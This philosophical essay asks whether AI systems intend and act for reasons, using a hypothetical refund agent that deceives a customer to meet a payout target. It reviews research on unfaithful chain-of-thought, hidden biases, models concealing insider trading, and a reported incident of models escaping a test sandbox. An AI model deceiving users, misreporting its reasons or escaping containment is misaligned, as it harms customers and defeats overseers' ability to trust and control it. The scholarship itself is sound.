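Neither theory satisfies someone who thinks a machine's states are about something only *for us*. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, compares a person who sees a dog in a yard with a thermometer that reads 22°C. If there is no dog, the person is mistaken. If the room is colder than 22°C, the thermometer has malfunctioned, but it has not made a mistake, because the reading means nothing to it. The thermometer's aboutness is derived from the people who made it and use it, while the person's is intrinsic, or "original", as other philosophers call it. Powers had much the same contrast in mind when he required a computer's states to be internal.

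Keshet's argument runs as follows.

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does.
2. Such an agent needs intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to take its actions as its own.
3. This kind of agency is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformer-based systems, which include nearly all current language models, have neither intrinsic intentionality nor that capacity.
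5. They are therefore not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a separate routine then picks one. Depending on its settings, the routine may always take the most likely token or choose at random among several. Random selection can produce different answers to the same prompt, which someone might take for a choice between alternatives. Keshet replies that randomness varies the answers without making the system their author.

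He is right about that, but the point shows less than his title suggests. Suppose the shop's engineers set the routine to always take the most likely token, and the agent refuses the kettle claim every time. Removing the randomness would not tell us whether the agent chose to refuse. That depends on the calculation that made refusal likely, which Keshet describes as statistical pattern-matching without any grasp of reasons. Millière and Buckner warn against the "redescription fallacy" of concluding that because a system was trained to predict tokens, it does nothing else. By the same reasoning, a piano could not produce harmony because it is only hammers hitting strings.

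Keshet instead points out that a model may generate the claim that people ought to keep their promises in one conversation and a defence of breaking them in another, without treating either statement as binding on it. This is a fair observation about many chatbots, and it is the instability problem again. He also argues, following John Searle and Stevan Harnad, that manipulating symbols does not give them meaning. He replies to functionalists, who think the right causal organisation is enough for a mind, that such organisation would not make the states meaningful for the system itself.

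It is not clear what would give a system intrinsic intentionality. If felt experience is required, the argument is about consciousness, but Keshet does not say this, and he allows that intrinsic intentionality may have a purely physical basis. The thermometer example suggests testing whether the system can be mistaken, and language models may pass that test. Millière and Buckner describe how researchers could trace a wrong verb to an inner state that registers a singular subject as plural, then fix the verb by correcting the state. Given a suitable theory of the state's function, this would count as a mistake about the subject. Although engineers chose the training goal, nobody assigned the state that meaning.

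*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a similar argument by Jumbly Grindrod, who applies Ruth Millikan's theory of language to these systems. On this theory, a model's words can be about things because of the function they perform. According to the overview, however, this would not show that the model uses the words intentionally. That seems correct, and it is also a problem for any argument that infers intention directly from the fact that words are about something.

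Deborah Johnson, by contrast, granted in 2006 that computer systems have a kind of intentionality, but held that designers build it into them and users set it in motion. For her, the system acts only together with these people and is not a moral agent by itself. This account fits a calculator very well but the refund agent less well, because the shop set a target and wrote a policy, but no one there meant the agent to refuse a valid claim. Johnson could reply that tools often do things nobody intended, which would make the false letter an accident. But the letter would be hard to call an accident if the agent regularly came up with whatever excuse got a refusal through.

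### Defining intention by what would make an alternative as good

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, try to define intention precisely enough to test for it. They define the intention *with which* an agent acts, as when Bob sets fire to his garage with the intention of collecting the insurance. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would have made some other action just as good for it. If Bob were going to get the insurance money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire. He knew the fire would also destroy Alice's car, but he did not intend that, because he would still want to burn the garage if her car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

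The idea needs two refinements. First, we must be able to guarantee several outcomes together. Suppose Alice gives to charity because she wants to help, to look good to her friends and to pay less tax, but no single one of these benefits would be enough to make her give. We must guarantee no more outcomes than we need, or the charity's newsletter would count as intended too. Second, we must allow for chance, because an agent may intend an outcome in some circumstances but not in others, where it would have happened anyway.

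The formal version uses a causal diagram with three kinds of variable: the agent's decision, the events that may depend on it, and the agent's utility, which is a number for how good the result is by its own lights. Call the policy that the agent followed π. It intentionally caused an outcome if:

1. the outcome belongs to a set of outcomes Y, and the actual circumstances belong to the set W in which we guarantee it;
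2. for some alternative policy π′, the expected utility of π is no greater than the expected utility of π′ *with the outcomes in Y fixed, in the circumstances W, as they would be under π*;
3. no smaller Y or W would do.

We can apply this to the kettle with some invented payoffs. The agent gets 10 points if the month's payouts stay under the target and 4 if its decision follows the refund policy. Paying for the kettle would take the total over the target. If the customer learns that her receipt was in the file, she will appeal and win, and the shop will have to pay. So refusing with the false letter earns 10 points, paying earns 4, and refusing with an honest letter earns nothing. The table shows what happens to the two alternatives when we guarantee various outcomes.

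| Outcome guaranteed | Paying | Refusing honestly | Did the agent intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 | |
| Payouts stay under the target | 14 | 10 | Yes |
| The customer is out of pocket | 4 | 0 | No |
| The customer thinks the receipt was missing | 4 | 10 | Yes |

An outcome counts as intended if guaranteeing it brings either alternative up to at least 10. Staying under the target clearly meets this test. The customer's loss would be guaranteed if her bank were going to mislay any refund she got, but the shop's money would still be gone, so neither alternative improves and her loss is only a side effect. Her false belief would be guaranteed if she were going to think the receipt was missing no matter what the letter contained. She would then not appeal, and an honest refusal would do as well as a dishonest one. The agent therefore intended to deceive her, as a means of staying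 under its target.

Chance matters if the agent cannot see the running total. Suppose it thinks the month is equally likely to be busy, in which case one more refund would push payouts over the target, or quiet, in which case it would not. Refusing the refund still earns 10. Paying it earns 4 in a busy month and 14 in a quiet one, which averages 9, so the agent refuses. To make paying at least as good as refusing, we only need to guarantee that payouts stay under the target in busy months. So if the month turns out to be quiet, the agent did not intentionally keep payouts under the target, because they would have stayed under it anyway.

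Some of these results depend on the modeller's choices. If the only alternative were to pay, the false belief would no longer count as intended, as the table shows. If a single variable recorded whether the shop or the customer ended up with the money, the customer's loss would count as intended, because guaranteeing that the shop kept the money would also guarantee the target. Calling the loss a side effect also leaves open whether the agent wronged the customer intentionally, as in the case of the man who pumped poisoned water for his pay.

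We seldom know a real system's utilities, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version. We change the situation so that the outcome is certain, and see whether the system behaves differently. One program had learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it ignored the coin and kept going right, so it had not intended to get the coin. A program trained with coins in many places did change course. Ward and colleagues also told GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to make a user say "banana". It stopped trying once the user had said the word, but carried on when the user said "apple".

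In another test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him, but Ward and colleagues suggest that the mention of C-4 may instead have made the model recognise what it was translating, or shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. A change in wording can affect more than the outcome the experimenter meant to fix.

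The definition also takes for granted much of what interpretivists and representationalists argue about. It assumes that the agent has a utility function and a causal model of its surroundings. The two versions of the definition agree only for systems that adapt optimally to every change. Ward and colleagues admit that the behavioural version covers a very broad range of systems. For example, a thermostat would seem to intend the room to be warm, because it stops heating once we guarantee that the room is warm.

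A harder case is the preset refusal that was sent when the refund agent reached its text limit. If we had told the agent that the target was already safe, it might have stopped deliberating about the target, decided before the limit and paid the refund. In that case its output would have changed, so the behavioural test would have counted the refusal as intended, even though the agent never decided to refuse.

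### Measuring functional intentionality

Chiappetta and Mahari want a measure for regulators and developers, and they leave consciousness and moral agency out of it. By functional intentionality they mean a profile of behaviour with five dimensions. An evaluator scores a system from 0 to 4 on each:

- purpose, or keeping to a stable objective;
- foresight, or anticipating consequences;
- volition, or starting things without a prompt;
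- temporal commitment, or persisting over time and through interruptions;
- coherence, or fitting means to ends consistently.

The average places the system on one of five levels, and higher levels call for closer oversight. They imagine an assistant that drafts contracts for a lawyer and scores about 3.0, the second-highest level. They would then have the lawyer approve important clauses, or would limit what the assistant remembers between drafts. They regard intentionality as something developers can adjust, because such design choices raise or lower the score.

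The refund agent might score 4 for purpose, 2 for foresight, 2 for volition, 3 for temporal commitment and 3 for coherence. That averages 2.8, which is level 2. If the shop let it carry its plans over from month to month, its temporal commitment might rise to 4 and its average to 3.0, which is level 3. This is useful to know before changing the software. But weighting the five scores equally can hide a very low score on one of them. An agent with full marks for everything except foresight, where it scored 0, would average 3.2 and also be on level 3, even though it could not foresee the results of its actions. Chiappetta and Mahari say that they have not yet validated the test, and that systems might behave differently when they are being evaluated.

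The score also describes a system in general, whereas blame usually concerns a particular act. We can't use it to determine whether the agent meant to deceive the customer about her receipt. We can use Ward and colleagues' definition for that, at least on its assumptions, and it adds little to the classical notion of intention. The test is what the agent would have done if a certain outcome had not depended on its action, much as we asked whether Mary would have eaten the asparagus had it been unhealthy. The definition makes that question measurable but omits Davidson's requirement that the reason actually cause the act, which is why the preset form is a difficult case for it.

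The five-part score is more mixed. Three of its parts, purpose, persistence and coherence, are features of planning that Bratman described, and measuring them by degrees does not make them new. The other two, volition and foresight, are not required for intention. An agent can intend what it does without having started it unprompted or thought far ahead, so a system that scores higher on these two does not necessarily have more of what Anscombe and Davidson called intention. A claims clerk who does only what his manager tells him, and never thinks past the end of the day, would score low on both, yet he refuses claims as intentionally as anyone else.

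## Whether the reasons an AI system gives are the causes of what it does

The refund agent said it refused the kettle claim because the receipt was missing. On Davidson's second condition, this was the agent's reason only if it caused the refusal. If the agent had overlooked the receipt in the file, a false belief that it was missing could have caused the refusal.

Language models can produce a fluent justification for almost any output, so their stated reasons are a poor place to start when explaining what they do, although we usually start there with people. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven models decide on job, loan and university applications, and compared their decisions on versions of each application that differed in one detail. One pair of loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4,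 an Anthropic model, rejected one, and its stated reason was that the applicant's debts were too high for his income. It approved the other on the ground that his creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. It did not cite religion in either case. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

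The debts may still have been one cause of each decision, but they can't explain why the decisions differed, because the debts were the same in both cases.

### Structuring and triggering causes

The philosopher Fred Dretske distinguished triggering causes from structuring causes. When a thermostat turns on the heating, the triggering cause is the fall in temperature, which sets off the heating at that moment. The structuring cause is whatever made the thermostat respond to cold by turning on the heating, such as an electrician wiring it to the boiler. Similarly, the customer's message triggered the refund agent's refusal. The agent's training and the shop's instructions are structuring causes, which help explain why a message like hers led to a refusal and not a payment.

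In *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, Sandis (2021) distinguishes the reasons *why* someone acts from the reasons *for which* she acts, which are her motivating reasons. Oversleeping may explain why I missed a lecture, but I did not miss it for that reason. Sandis grants that a robot's programming and surroundings explain its behaviour, and asks whether robots can also have motivating reasons. He thinks this matters because machines that make important decisions for us should make them for reasons.

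We can't answer his question by sorting causes into triggering and structuring ones. The customer's message was a trigger whether the agent weighed its contents or merely reacted to the word "cracked". The payout target was a structuring cause whether the agent was trying to meet it or the mention of money just made refusals more likely. Dretske thought that beliefs and desires are structuring causes of behaviour, so a structuring cause can be a reason for which someone acts. But to act for a reason, the agent must also represent the consideration and take it to count in favour of the act. An experiment that shows only that an input changed an output has found a reason why the output changed, but hasn't shown that the agent acted for that reason.

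### What models leave out

Many current models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers test whether this text includes what caused the answer by introducing a known influence and checking whether the text mentions it. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). Young extended the experiment to twelve models with publicly available weights.

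Young asked each model 498 questions without a hint, then again with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint was that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, and another was that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. Young counted a hint as influential only if the model switched to the hinted answer, which happened 10,276 times. A separate model judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The models acknowledged a hint from a stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, but a hint about their own earlier answer only 35.5% of the time.

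No single percentage here deserves much weight. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues had found, and Young suggests this is because the new hints were more explicit, the judge was more lenient and the model itself may have changed. Another way of scoring the same responses raised the overall figure to 82.6%. The reliable finding is that every model sometimes left out a hint that had changed its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports similar failures on ordinary test questions without planted hints, including cases where models used different reasoning to support the same answer to two contradictory questions.

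A keyword search also found mentions of the hints in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress what they have recognised, although the models were asked only to choose one of four options, not to explain their choice. The gap matters more for the refund agent, which owes the customer an explanation. If its chain of thought plainly stated that the target was close, an auditor who read only its letters to customers could miss this.

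A reason that an AI system gives after acting may not have existed when it acted. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) told two models to secretly choose one of ten numbered options and reply only "DONE". Up to that point, every run had the same text and therefore the same internal state, so no run could contain a choice that the others didn't. When Shkolnikov later asked which option the models had chosen, their answers ranged over all ten, and their explanations matched whichever option they had just named. When the instructions had supplied a choice and a reason, the models reported both correctly. The models can therefore report an earlier reason, but they also give reasons when there was no earlier one to report.

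### People misreport their reasons too

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. None of them mentioned the stockings' position when explaining their choice, and when asked directly, nearly all denied that it had affected them.

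In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words, including the pair "ocean" and "moon", and later named a detergent. Memorising such pairs raised the rate at which students gave the expected word, here "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could remember the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mothers used it.

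Nisbett and Wilson also describe an experiment by Norman Maier in which people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. Many were stuck until Maier casually set a cord swinging, after which they tied a weight to one cord and used it as a pendulum. Fewer than a third of them mentioned his hint. Some had first seen him twirl a weight on a cord, which helped nobody. All of these people credited the twirling and denied that the swinging cord had played a part.

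Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by judging what would be a plausible cause, not by observing the actual one. Their explanations are right when the real cause happens to be plausible. Critics have objected that this conclusion goes too far and that some of the statistics were faulty. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong.

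The shoppers misreported their reasons, but they still acted for reasons. A shopper wanted to pick the best pair, believed that the pair on the right was the best, and picked it because of that desire and belief. The pair's position helped to cause the belief, and was merely an explanatory reason for the choice. An influence that someone doesn't mention can therefore be compatible with the reason they give. The same may be true of a model that follows the Stanford professor's hint. If the model has beliefs at all, the hint may have made it believe that the answer was correct, and it may have given the answer for that reason.

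The experiments weaken a system's own explanation as evidence of why it acted. People may have an advantage here, because we have plenty of other evidence that they act for reasons, and we can often check a person's account against years of behaviour. It is unclear whether a language model has any special access to its own states. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes one model that learned to predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. But when researchers asked models whether sentences were grammatical, each model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

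### Whether the stated reason does any work

Even if a model's explanation leaves out one cause of what it did, the reason it gave may also have been a cause. To find out, we have to change that reason and see whether the model acts differently.

Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested whether a model's stated reasons affect its choices, using questions about films and other subjects. A model chose one candidate from a list with short profiles, then explained why it had ruled out another. In one example, the model said it had rejected a film because the profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence giving a date of death, and the model switched to that film. Adding an irrelevant sentence about Chilean football in the same place instead did not change its choice.

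We would expect that result if the missing fact had been the reason, but it did not hold in every run. When three models chose among four candidates, cases in which only the relevant sentence changed the choice outnumbered cases in which only the irrelevant one did by about 3.6 to 1. Rastogi found no reliable difference between relevant and irrelevant sentences added to the rejected candidate's profile with three other models, or with six candidates. With six, even an irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when it was added to the rejected candidate's profile than when it was added to one the model had not mentioned. In roughly 32% of the specific rejections, the fact the model called missing was actually present, like the customer's receipt.

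Other researchers intervene inside the model. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave models puzzles that required looking up a chain of two to six facts about invented words and writing down each step. They ran a second version of each puzzle in which one step had a different result. Then they copied the internal activity at that written step from the second run into the first, a technique called activation patching. If the model was using the step, its final answer should change to a specific word the researchers could work out in advance. For Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, this happened at 76.9% of steps, compared with 11.3% when they patched random positions. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the figure was 54.8%, and it fell to about 30% on six-step puzzles.

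So a model's stated reasoning can cause its answer. But the puzzles required the model to work through those steps, whereas a refund decision need not depend on the reason given in the letter. The method also gave lower figures than the usual test, in which researchers edit the written step and let the model continue. That test changed the answer 88.2% of the time in the larger model.

Patching can also locate an influence that no reader would notice. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) gave two models people's accounts of their own ethical disputes. In some prompts, the user suggested that the writer was in the wrong. The suggestion reduced agreement with the community's verdicts from 76.2% to 72.6% in one model and from 72.3% to 62.5% in the other. The researchers found open acknowledgement of the suggestion in at least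 4 of 500 responses from the first model and 113 of 500 from the second. Patching traced much of the suggestion's influence to the model's internal activity at the words of the question and at spaces, line breaks and punctuation marks.

An AI system's explanation may draw on what caused its decision, or it may be a plausible story made up from the decision alone. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, added a sentence saying that an expert favoured a particular wrong answer, which made three models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to give it. When asked afterwards why they had chosen it, three of the four models tested mentioned the expert in at most 1.8% of cases. The expert's opinion could still have shaped these explanations without appearing in them, so the omission doesn't show that they were made up from the decision alone.

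Examining a model's internal activity did not settle the question either. In one model, Eftekharizadeh found a pattern of activity that indicated almost perfectly which answer the expert had named, and changing it altered what the model was likely to write in its explanation. But changing a pattern fitted to scrambled labels, which carried no information about the expert's choice, had 61 to 76% as much effect. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that nobody has established a connection, since the model may use the expert's opinion in its explanation by some other route.

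*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) gives better evidence of a connection between a model's reports and its choices. The researchers trained a model to choose products for a hundred fictional characters, such as washing machines for Gregor Samsa. Each character had hidden preferences about five features, such as noise and price, which the model could learn only from examples of choices. They then asked the model how much each feature mattered. Early in training, its choices correlated well with the hidden preferences (0.82), but its reports correlated poorly with its choices (0.25). Later the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report anything.

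To see whether the accurate reports had the same source as the choices, Atkinson and colleagues measured which internal components contributed to each. On a scale where 1 means identical patterns of contribution, the average similarity was 0.34 in versions of the model that reported accurately and 0.08 in those that didn't. But they built every accurate version on the later stage of training and every inaccurate version on the earlier one, so some other difference between the stages might explain the gap. If the result holds up, a model's report of its reasons can at least sometimes depend on the reasons themselves, and not only on a theory of which reasons would be plausible.

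### A test for the refund agent

The shop can run its agent on the same claim hundreds of times, which it could not do with a clerk, who would remember the claim. To run the test, the engineers make two changes to the kettle case. In half the runs, they leave the receipt among the customer's other attachments, and in the other half they copy it to the top of the file with a note confirming that it is valid. Independently, they delete the payout target in half the runs. The table gives the number of refusals we would expect in 100 runs if the cause were perfectly reliable.

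| What causes the refusals | Receipt as filed, target | Receipt obvious, target | Receipt as filed, no target | Receipt obvious, no target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent overlooks the receipt | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| The payout target | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Either is enough | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Both are needed | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Real results will be less tidy. If the four figures were 90, 80, 15 and 5, the target would have raised average refusals from 10 to 85, and leaving the receipt among the attachments would have raised them only from 42.5 to 52.5. We could then be fairly confident that the target was the main cause of the refusals. But averages can't distinguish a case where either cause is enough from one where both are needed, because each factor changes refusals by 50 on average in both cases. To tell them apart, we need the four separate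 figures.

If either cause is enough, we can't tell from the test which one produced the original refusal. The agent is then like Larry, who had two reasons to visit the barber and went for only one of them. If both are needed, pressure to meet the target may have made the agent read carelessly, so that it believed the receipt was missing. Or it may have wanted to refuse all along, and done so only when it had a believable excuse. The missing receipt would be its motivating reason in the first case but only a pretext in the second. To decide between these cases, we would need evidence of whether the agent registered the receipt before it refused.

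Rastogi's results show why the test needs controls. The engineers should also put an irrelevant document at the top of the file, and replace the payout target with a target for something else, such as letter length. Otherwise, they can't rule out that the agent is reacting to any change in those places.

A target can also affect behaviour without working as a goal. Shkolnikov put models in the role of a trading system that had profited from inside information and had to report to a manager. Giving the system the objective of maximising returns made the models more inclined to conceal the tip when concealment would protect the profits and, to a lesser extent, when it would forfeit them. Shkolnikov treats this comparison as exploratory because the models did not reliably grasp the payoffs. The refund test could include a similar check, using claims that the manufacturer pays and that do not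 count towards the target. An agent that refused those claims as often as the others would not meet Davidson's first condition, because it would not be refusing in the belief that this kept payouts down.

In the same experiment, the models were more inclined to conceal the tip when the manager did not already know about it, by 33 percentage points in one model and 13 in the other. The difference varied widely with the wording of the question. The corresponding change for the refund agent would be to tell it that the customer already has confirmation that her receipt arrived. If it then stopped writing that the receipt was missing, we would have some evidence that it had written this to mislead her.

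Even a clear result would not rule out a deviant causal chain, because the preset form that went out when the agent ran out of room may also have depended on the target. The engineers would also have to intervene at the point of decision, perhaps by patching in activity from a run without a target, and check that the agent itself then decided to pay.

### An objective supplied from outside

Even if the target causes the system's behaviour, the shop supplied that target. Shkolnikov argues that in such cases the behaviour is no evidence that the system has an objective of its own. He defines agency as behaviour driven by an objective that belongs to the system, and compares this to Davidson's requirement that a reason cause the action.

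1. A model's training and its inputs determine its response, apart from any random selection of tokens, which supplies no objective.
2. If an objective in the prompt or the training already explains the behaviour, we do not need to assume a further objective belonging to the model.
3. The behaviour is therefore no evidence of such an objective.

Shkolnikov calls this an identifiability problem, because the same behaviour fits both accounts. He applies it to a 2026 incident in which models taking a cybersecurity test escaped the environment meant to isolate them and broke into outside systems. The test supplied the objective, and the surrounding software kept prompting the models to continue. He regards the incident as strong evidence of what the models can do and of the risk they pose, but not of malicious agency.

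He is right that behaviour equally likely on two accounts favours neither. But the second step treats an outside source and an inner objective as competing explanations, when often they are parts of the same one. A manager's order explains why a clerk refuses claims only because the clerk has taken on the aim of carrying it out. Similarly, the shop's target could explain the refund agent's behaviour by giving the agent a pro attitude towards low payouts. Neither of Davidson's two conditions concerns where an attitude came from. Whether an aim that someone else supplied can count as one's own in some stronger sense is a question about autonomy.

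The argument might also apply to people, since genes, upbringing and circumstances might explain everything a person does. Shkolnikov tries to avoid this by suggesting that living things, even a bacterium or a Venus flytrap, have a persistent internal state that their surroundings do not fully specify. But a model's present inputs do not fully specify its internal state either, because much of that state comes from training, as much of the flytrap's comes from evolution. If the refund agent kept refusing valid claims after the shop had deleted the target, Shkolnikov could still attribute the refusals to the agent's training. He could say the same of anything else a trained model did, so it is hard to see what behaviour could count as evidence against his argument.

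## Moral agency without mental states: functional criteria

It may be a long time before anyone can settle whether the refund agent wanted to keep payouts down. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) tried to make that question unnecessary by defining moral agency in terms of how a system changes and what effects it has. They left open whether the system believes, wants or feels anything, and called this approach "mind-less morality". If they are right, an AI system could be a moral agent without meeting either of Davidson's conditions.

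### Three criteria for agency

Floridi and Sanders begin by noting that we can describe the same thing in different ways for different purposes. In a conversation about a car, the owner might mention the garage and the burglar alarm, a mechanic the worn leather and the replacement engine, and an insurer the market value and the price of spare parts. Each uses a different level of abstraction, which is a finite, non-empty set of observables. An observable is a variable with a definite range of possible values, together with a statement of the feature it represents. The values at a given moment make up the system's state at that level, and its transition rules determine which states can follow.

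At a given level of abstraction, a system is an agent if it has three properties:

- interactivity: the system and its environment can act on each other;
- autonomy: the system can change its state without this being a direct response to interaction;
- adaptability: the system's interactions can change the transition rules by which it changes state.

An interactive system can change its state in response to input, and can affect its surroundings in turn. An autonomous system can also change its state without input. An adaptive system can change the rule that governs how it moves between states, so that the same state and input lead to a different result. Autonomy in this sense is thin, and a system could have it without having any purposes of its own.

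An ordinary thermostat is interactive but not autonomous, because it switches the heating only in response to the temperature. A simple refund program might pay every claim under £50 that comes with a receipt, refuse the rest, and use an internal timer to close a claim after thirty days of silence. This program is interactive and, if we count the timer as part of it, autonomous. But it is not adaptive, because it will treat the thousandth claim exactly as it treated the first.

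The refund agent is interactive because it reads claims and answers them, and autonomous because it reasons from one step to the next without waiting for a message. Suppose it also keeps notes on past claims and, after losing several appeals, starts asking customers for photographs. Someone who sees only the claims and letters will conclude that its rules have changed. An engineer who can also see the notes and the software will say that only the notes have changed, because the rule was always to read the notes and the claim and then generate a reply.

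| System | What we observe | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Temperature and heating | Yes | No | No |
| Fixed-rule program | Claims and letters | Yes | Yes | No |
| Refund agent | Claims and letters | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Refund agent | Claims, letters, notes and software | Yes | Yes | No |

Floridi and Sanders accept this kind of result. Their example is Menace, a machine Donald Michie built from matchboxes to play noughts and crosses. Each of about 300 boxes represents a position, and the coloured beads inside it represent the possible moves. The operator draws a bead at random from the box for the current position and makes that move. After a defeat, the operator removes the beads drawn, and after a draw or a win, adds more of the same colours, so that Menace eventually stops losing. Menace is an agent at the level of someone who watches a whole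 tournament, because that observer sees it change the way it plays. It is not an agent at the level of someone who watches a single game and can't see any such change, or of someone who can look into the boxes and sees one fixed rule and a changing supply of beads.

### From agent to moral agent

Floridi and Sanders add only one condition to agency to define moral agency. An agent is a moral agent if and only if it is capable of morally qualifiable action, and an action is morally qualifiable if and only if it can cause moral good or evil. They imagine two agents, H and W, who look after hospital patients. Both respond to data about the patients, change their own states and revise their procedures based on experience. H kills a patient and W cures one. One agent is human and the other is a machine, but we cannot tell which from what we have observed. Floridi and Sanders conclude that if either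 is a moral agent, both are.

This argument holds only if the chosen level leaves out nothing that matters to moral agency. We could not tell from the same observations whether H had murdered the patient or made an honest mistake, and we would want to know that before judging H. Floridi and Sanders would answer that the difference affects only whether H is responsible.

They also use a threshold to decide whether a moral agent is good or evil. A threshold function takes the values of all the observables and returns another value, and people agree in advance on a limit for that value, called the tolerance. The agent is morally good if the value always stays within the tolerance, and evil if any action makes the value exceed it. For an email filter, the function might be the percentage of messages it sorts wrongly. For the refund agent, it might be the percentage of valid claims refused in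 a month. If the agent refuses 3 valid claims out of 200, the value is 1.5%, so the agent is good with a tolerance of 2% but evil with a tolerance of 1%.

Floridi and Sanders say that human beings choose the tolerance by exercising ethical judgement. A harder problem is that the figure doesn't show why an agent refused a refund. A refund agent that overlooked three receipts and one that invented three excuses to stay under its payout target would both score 1.5%. We could separate them by adding an observable, such as whether the refusals stop when the shop deletes the target, but that is the test we used earlier to find out whether the target was the agent's reason. Making the threshold reflect more moral distinctions therefore requires building more of the classical account into the observables.

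### Accountability without responsibility

Floridi and Sanders agree that scolding an email filter would be absurd, so they separate accountability from responsibility. An agent is accountable for an outcome if it is the source of that outcome and the outcome can be morally evaluated. To be responsible, and so able to deserve praise or blame, the agent must also have the right intentional states. The refund agent could therefore be accountable for the customer's loss even if it had no mind.

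In an earlier paper, *Artificial Evil*, Floridi and Sanders argued that the traditional division of evils into moral and natural was incomplete. Moral evil, such as torture, comes from human agency, while natural evil, such as an earthquake, does not. They thought harm done by autonomous software was a hybrid that belonged in its own class.

They propose to censure artificial agents in three increasingly severe ways: monitoring and modifying them, disconnecting them from other systems, and deleting them without a backup. None of these is a punishment. One advantage, they argue, is that we can act without first finding a guilty person. That person can be hard to find because large teams write modern software, often using components whose origins they don't know, and programs interact in ways that nobody foresaw. The shop could withdraw its refund agent today and argue later about whether the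 fault lay with the payout target or the model's training. This is sensible, but it doesn't require the software to be a moral agent, since manufacturers already recall cars with faulty brakes.

Floridi and Sanders give several examples of moral agency without responsibility. Parents correct children who are too young to be responsible. A search-and-rescue dog saves lives, although it treats the search as a game. Oedipus tried to avoid killing his father but killed him without knowing who the man was.

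These cases support a distinction between doing something bad and deserving blame for it. They do not show that a moral agent can lack intentions, because Oedipus, the child and the dog all have them. The classical account can explain why killing his father was something Oedipus did, even though he did not intend it. Davidson would say that Oedipus intentionally struck a stranger, and the stranger was his father. Floridi and Sanders need a case with no mental states in which we still find something more than a cause. Their best candidate is software like the email filter, but if a filter lost an important message, most of us would regard the loss much as we regard damage from a leaking roof.

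They argue more directly that mental states should be left out because we cannot observe them from outside. But juries cannot observe intentions either and infer them from evidence, and intention remains relevant even when that evidence is poor. They also answer the objection that machines are not free by saying that such a system could have acted differently if it had chosen differently, but this helps only if we already agree that the system chooses.

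### Rivers, matchboxes and hidden code

The three criteria seem to admit too much. We could observe a river for a century, recording the rainfall, flow and flooding, but not the shape of the riverbed. Rain swells the river, and the river floods the fields, so it is interactive. Its water level keeps changing between storms, so it is autonomous. A great flood cuts a new channel, after which the same rainfall no longer floods the same places, so it is adaptive. The river also destroys houses, so at this level of abstraction it seems to be a moral agent.

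Floridi and Sanders could reply that we have chosen a bad level of abstraction, because a hydrologist who measured the riverbed would see a channel changing under one set of physical laws. That is true, but an engineer can say the same about Menace or the refund agent. If a fuller description shows that the river was never really adaptive, it should show the same about the software.

The criteria may also exclude too much. Suppose a claims clerk suffers a brain injury and can no longer learn from experience. He still knows his job, and he cheats a customer to earn a bonus. If we observe him only after the injury, he isn't adaptive and so isn't an agent by these criteria, yet he has plainly done something wrong. He would count as an agent if we observed his whole life, but it is odd that his moral agency when he cheats the customer should depend on which period we observe.

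Floridi and Sanders argue that some levels of abstraction are better than others, because we can compare how well they serve the purpose of the analysis, for example by how informative they are or how well they explain the data. They also think that the right level for most commercial software is the user's, because the user cannot read the code. But then the shop could stop its refund agent from being a moral agent by publishing the notes and the software, even though the agent would treat customers exactly as before. It is hard to see how secrecy could affect whether the agent can do wrong, though it may well affect whom we can hold to account.

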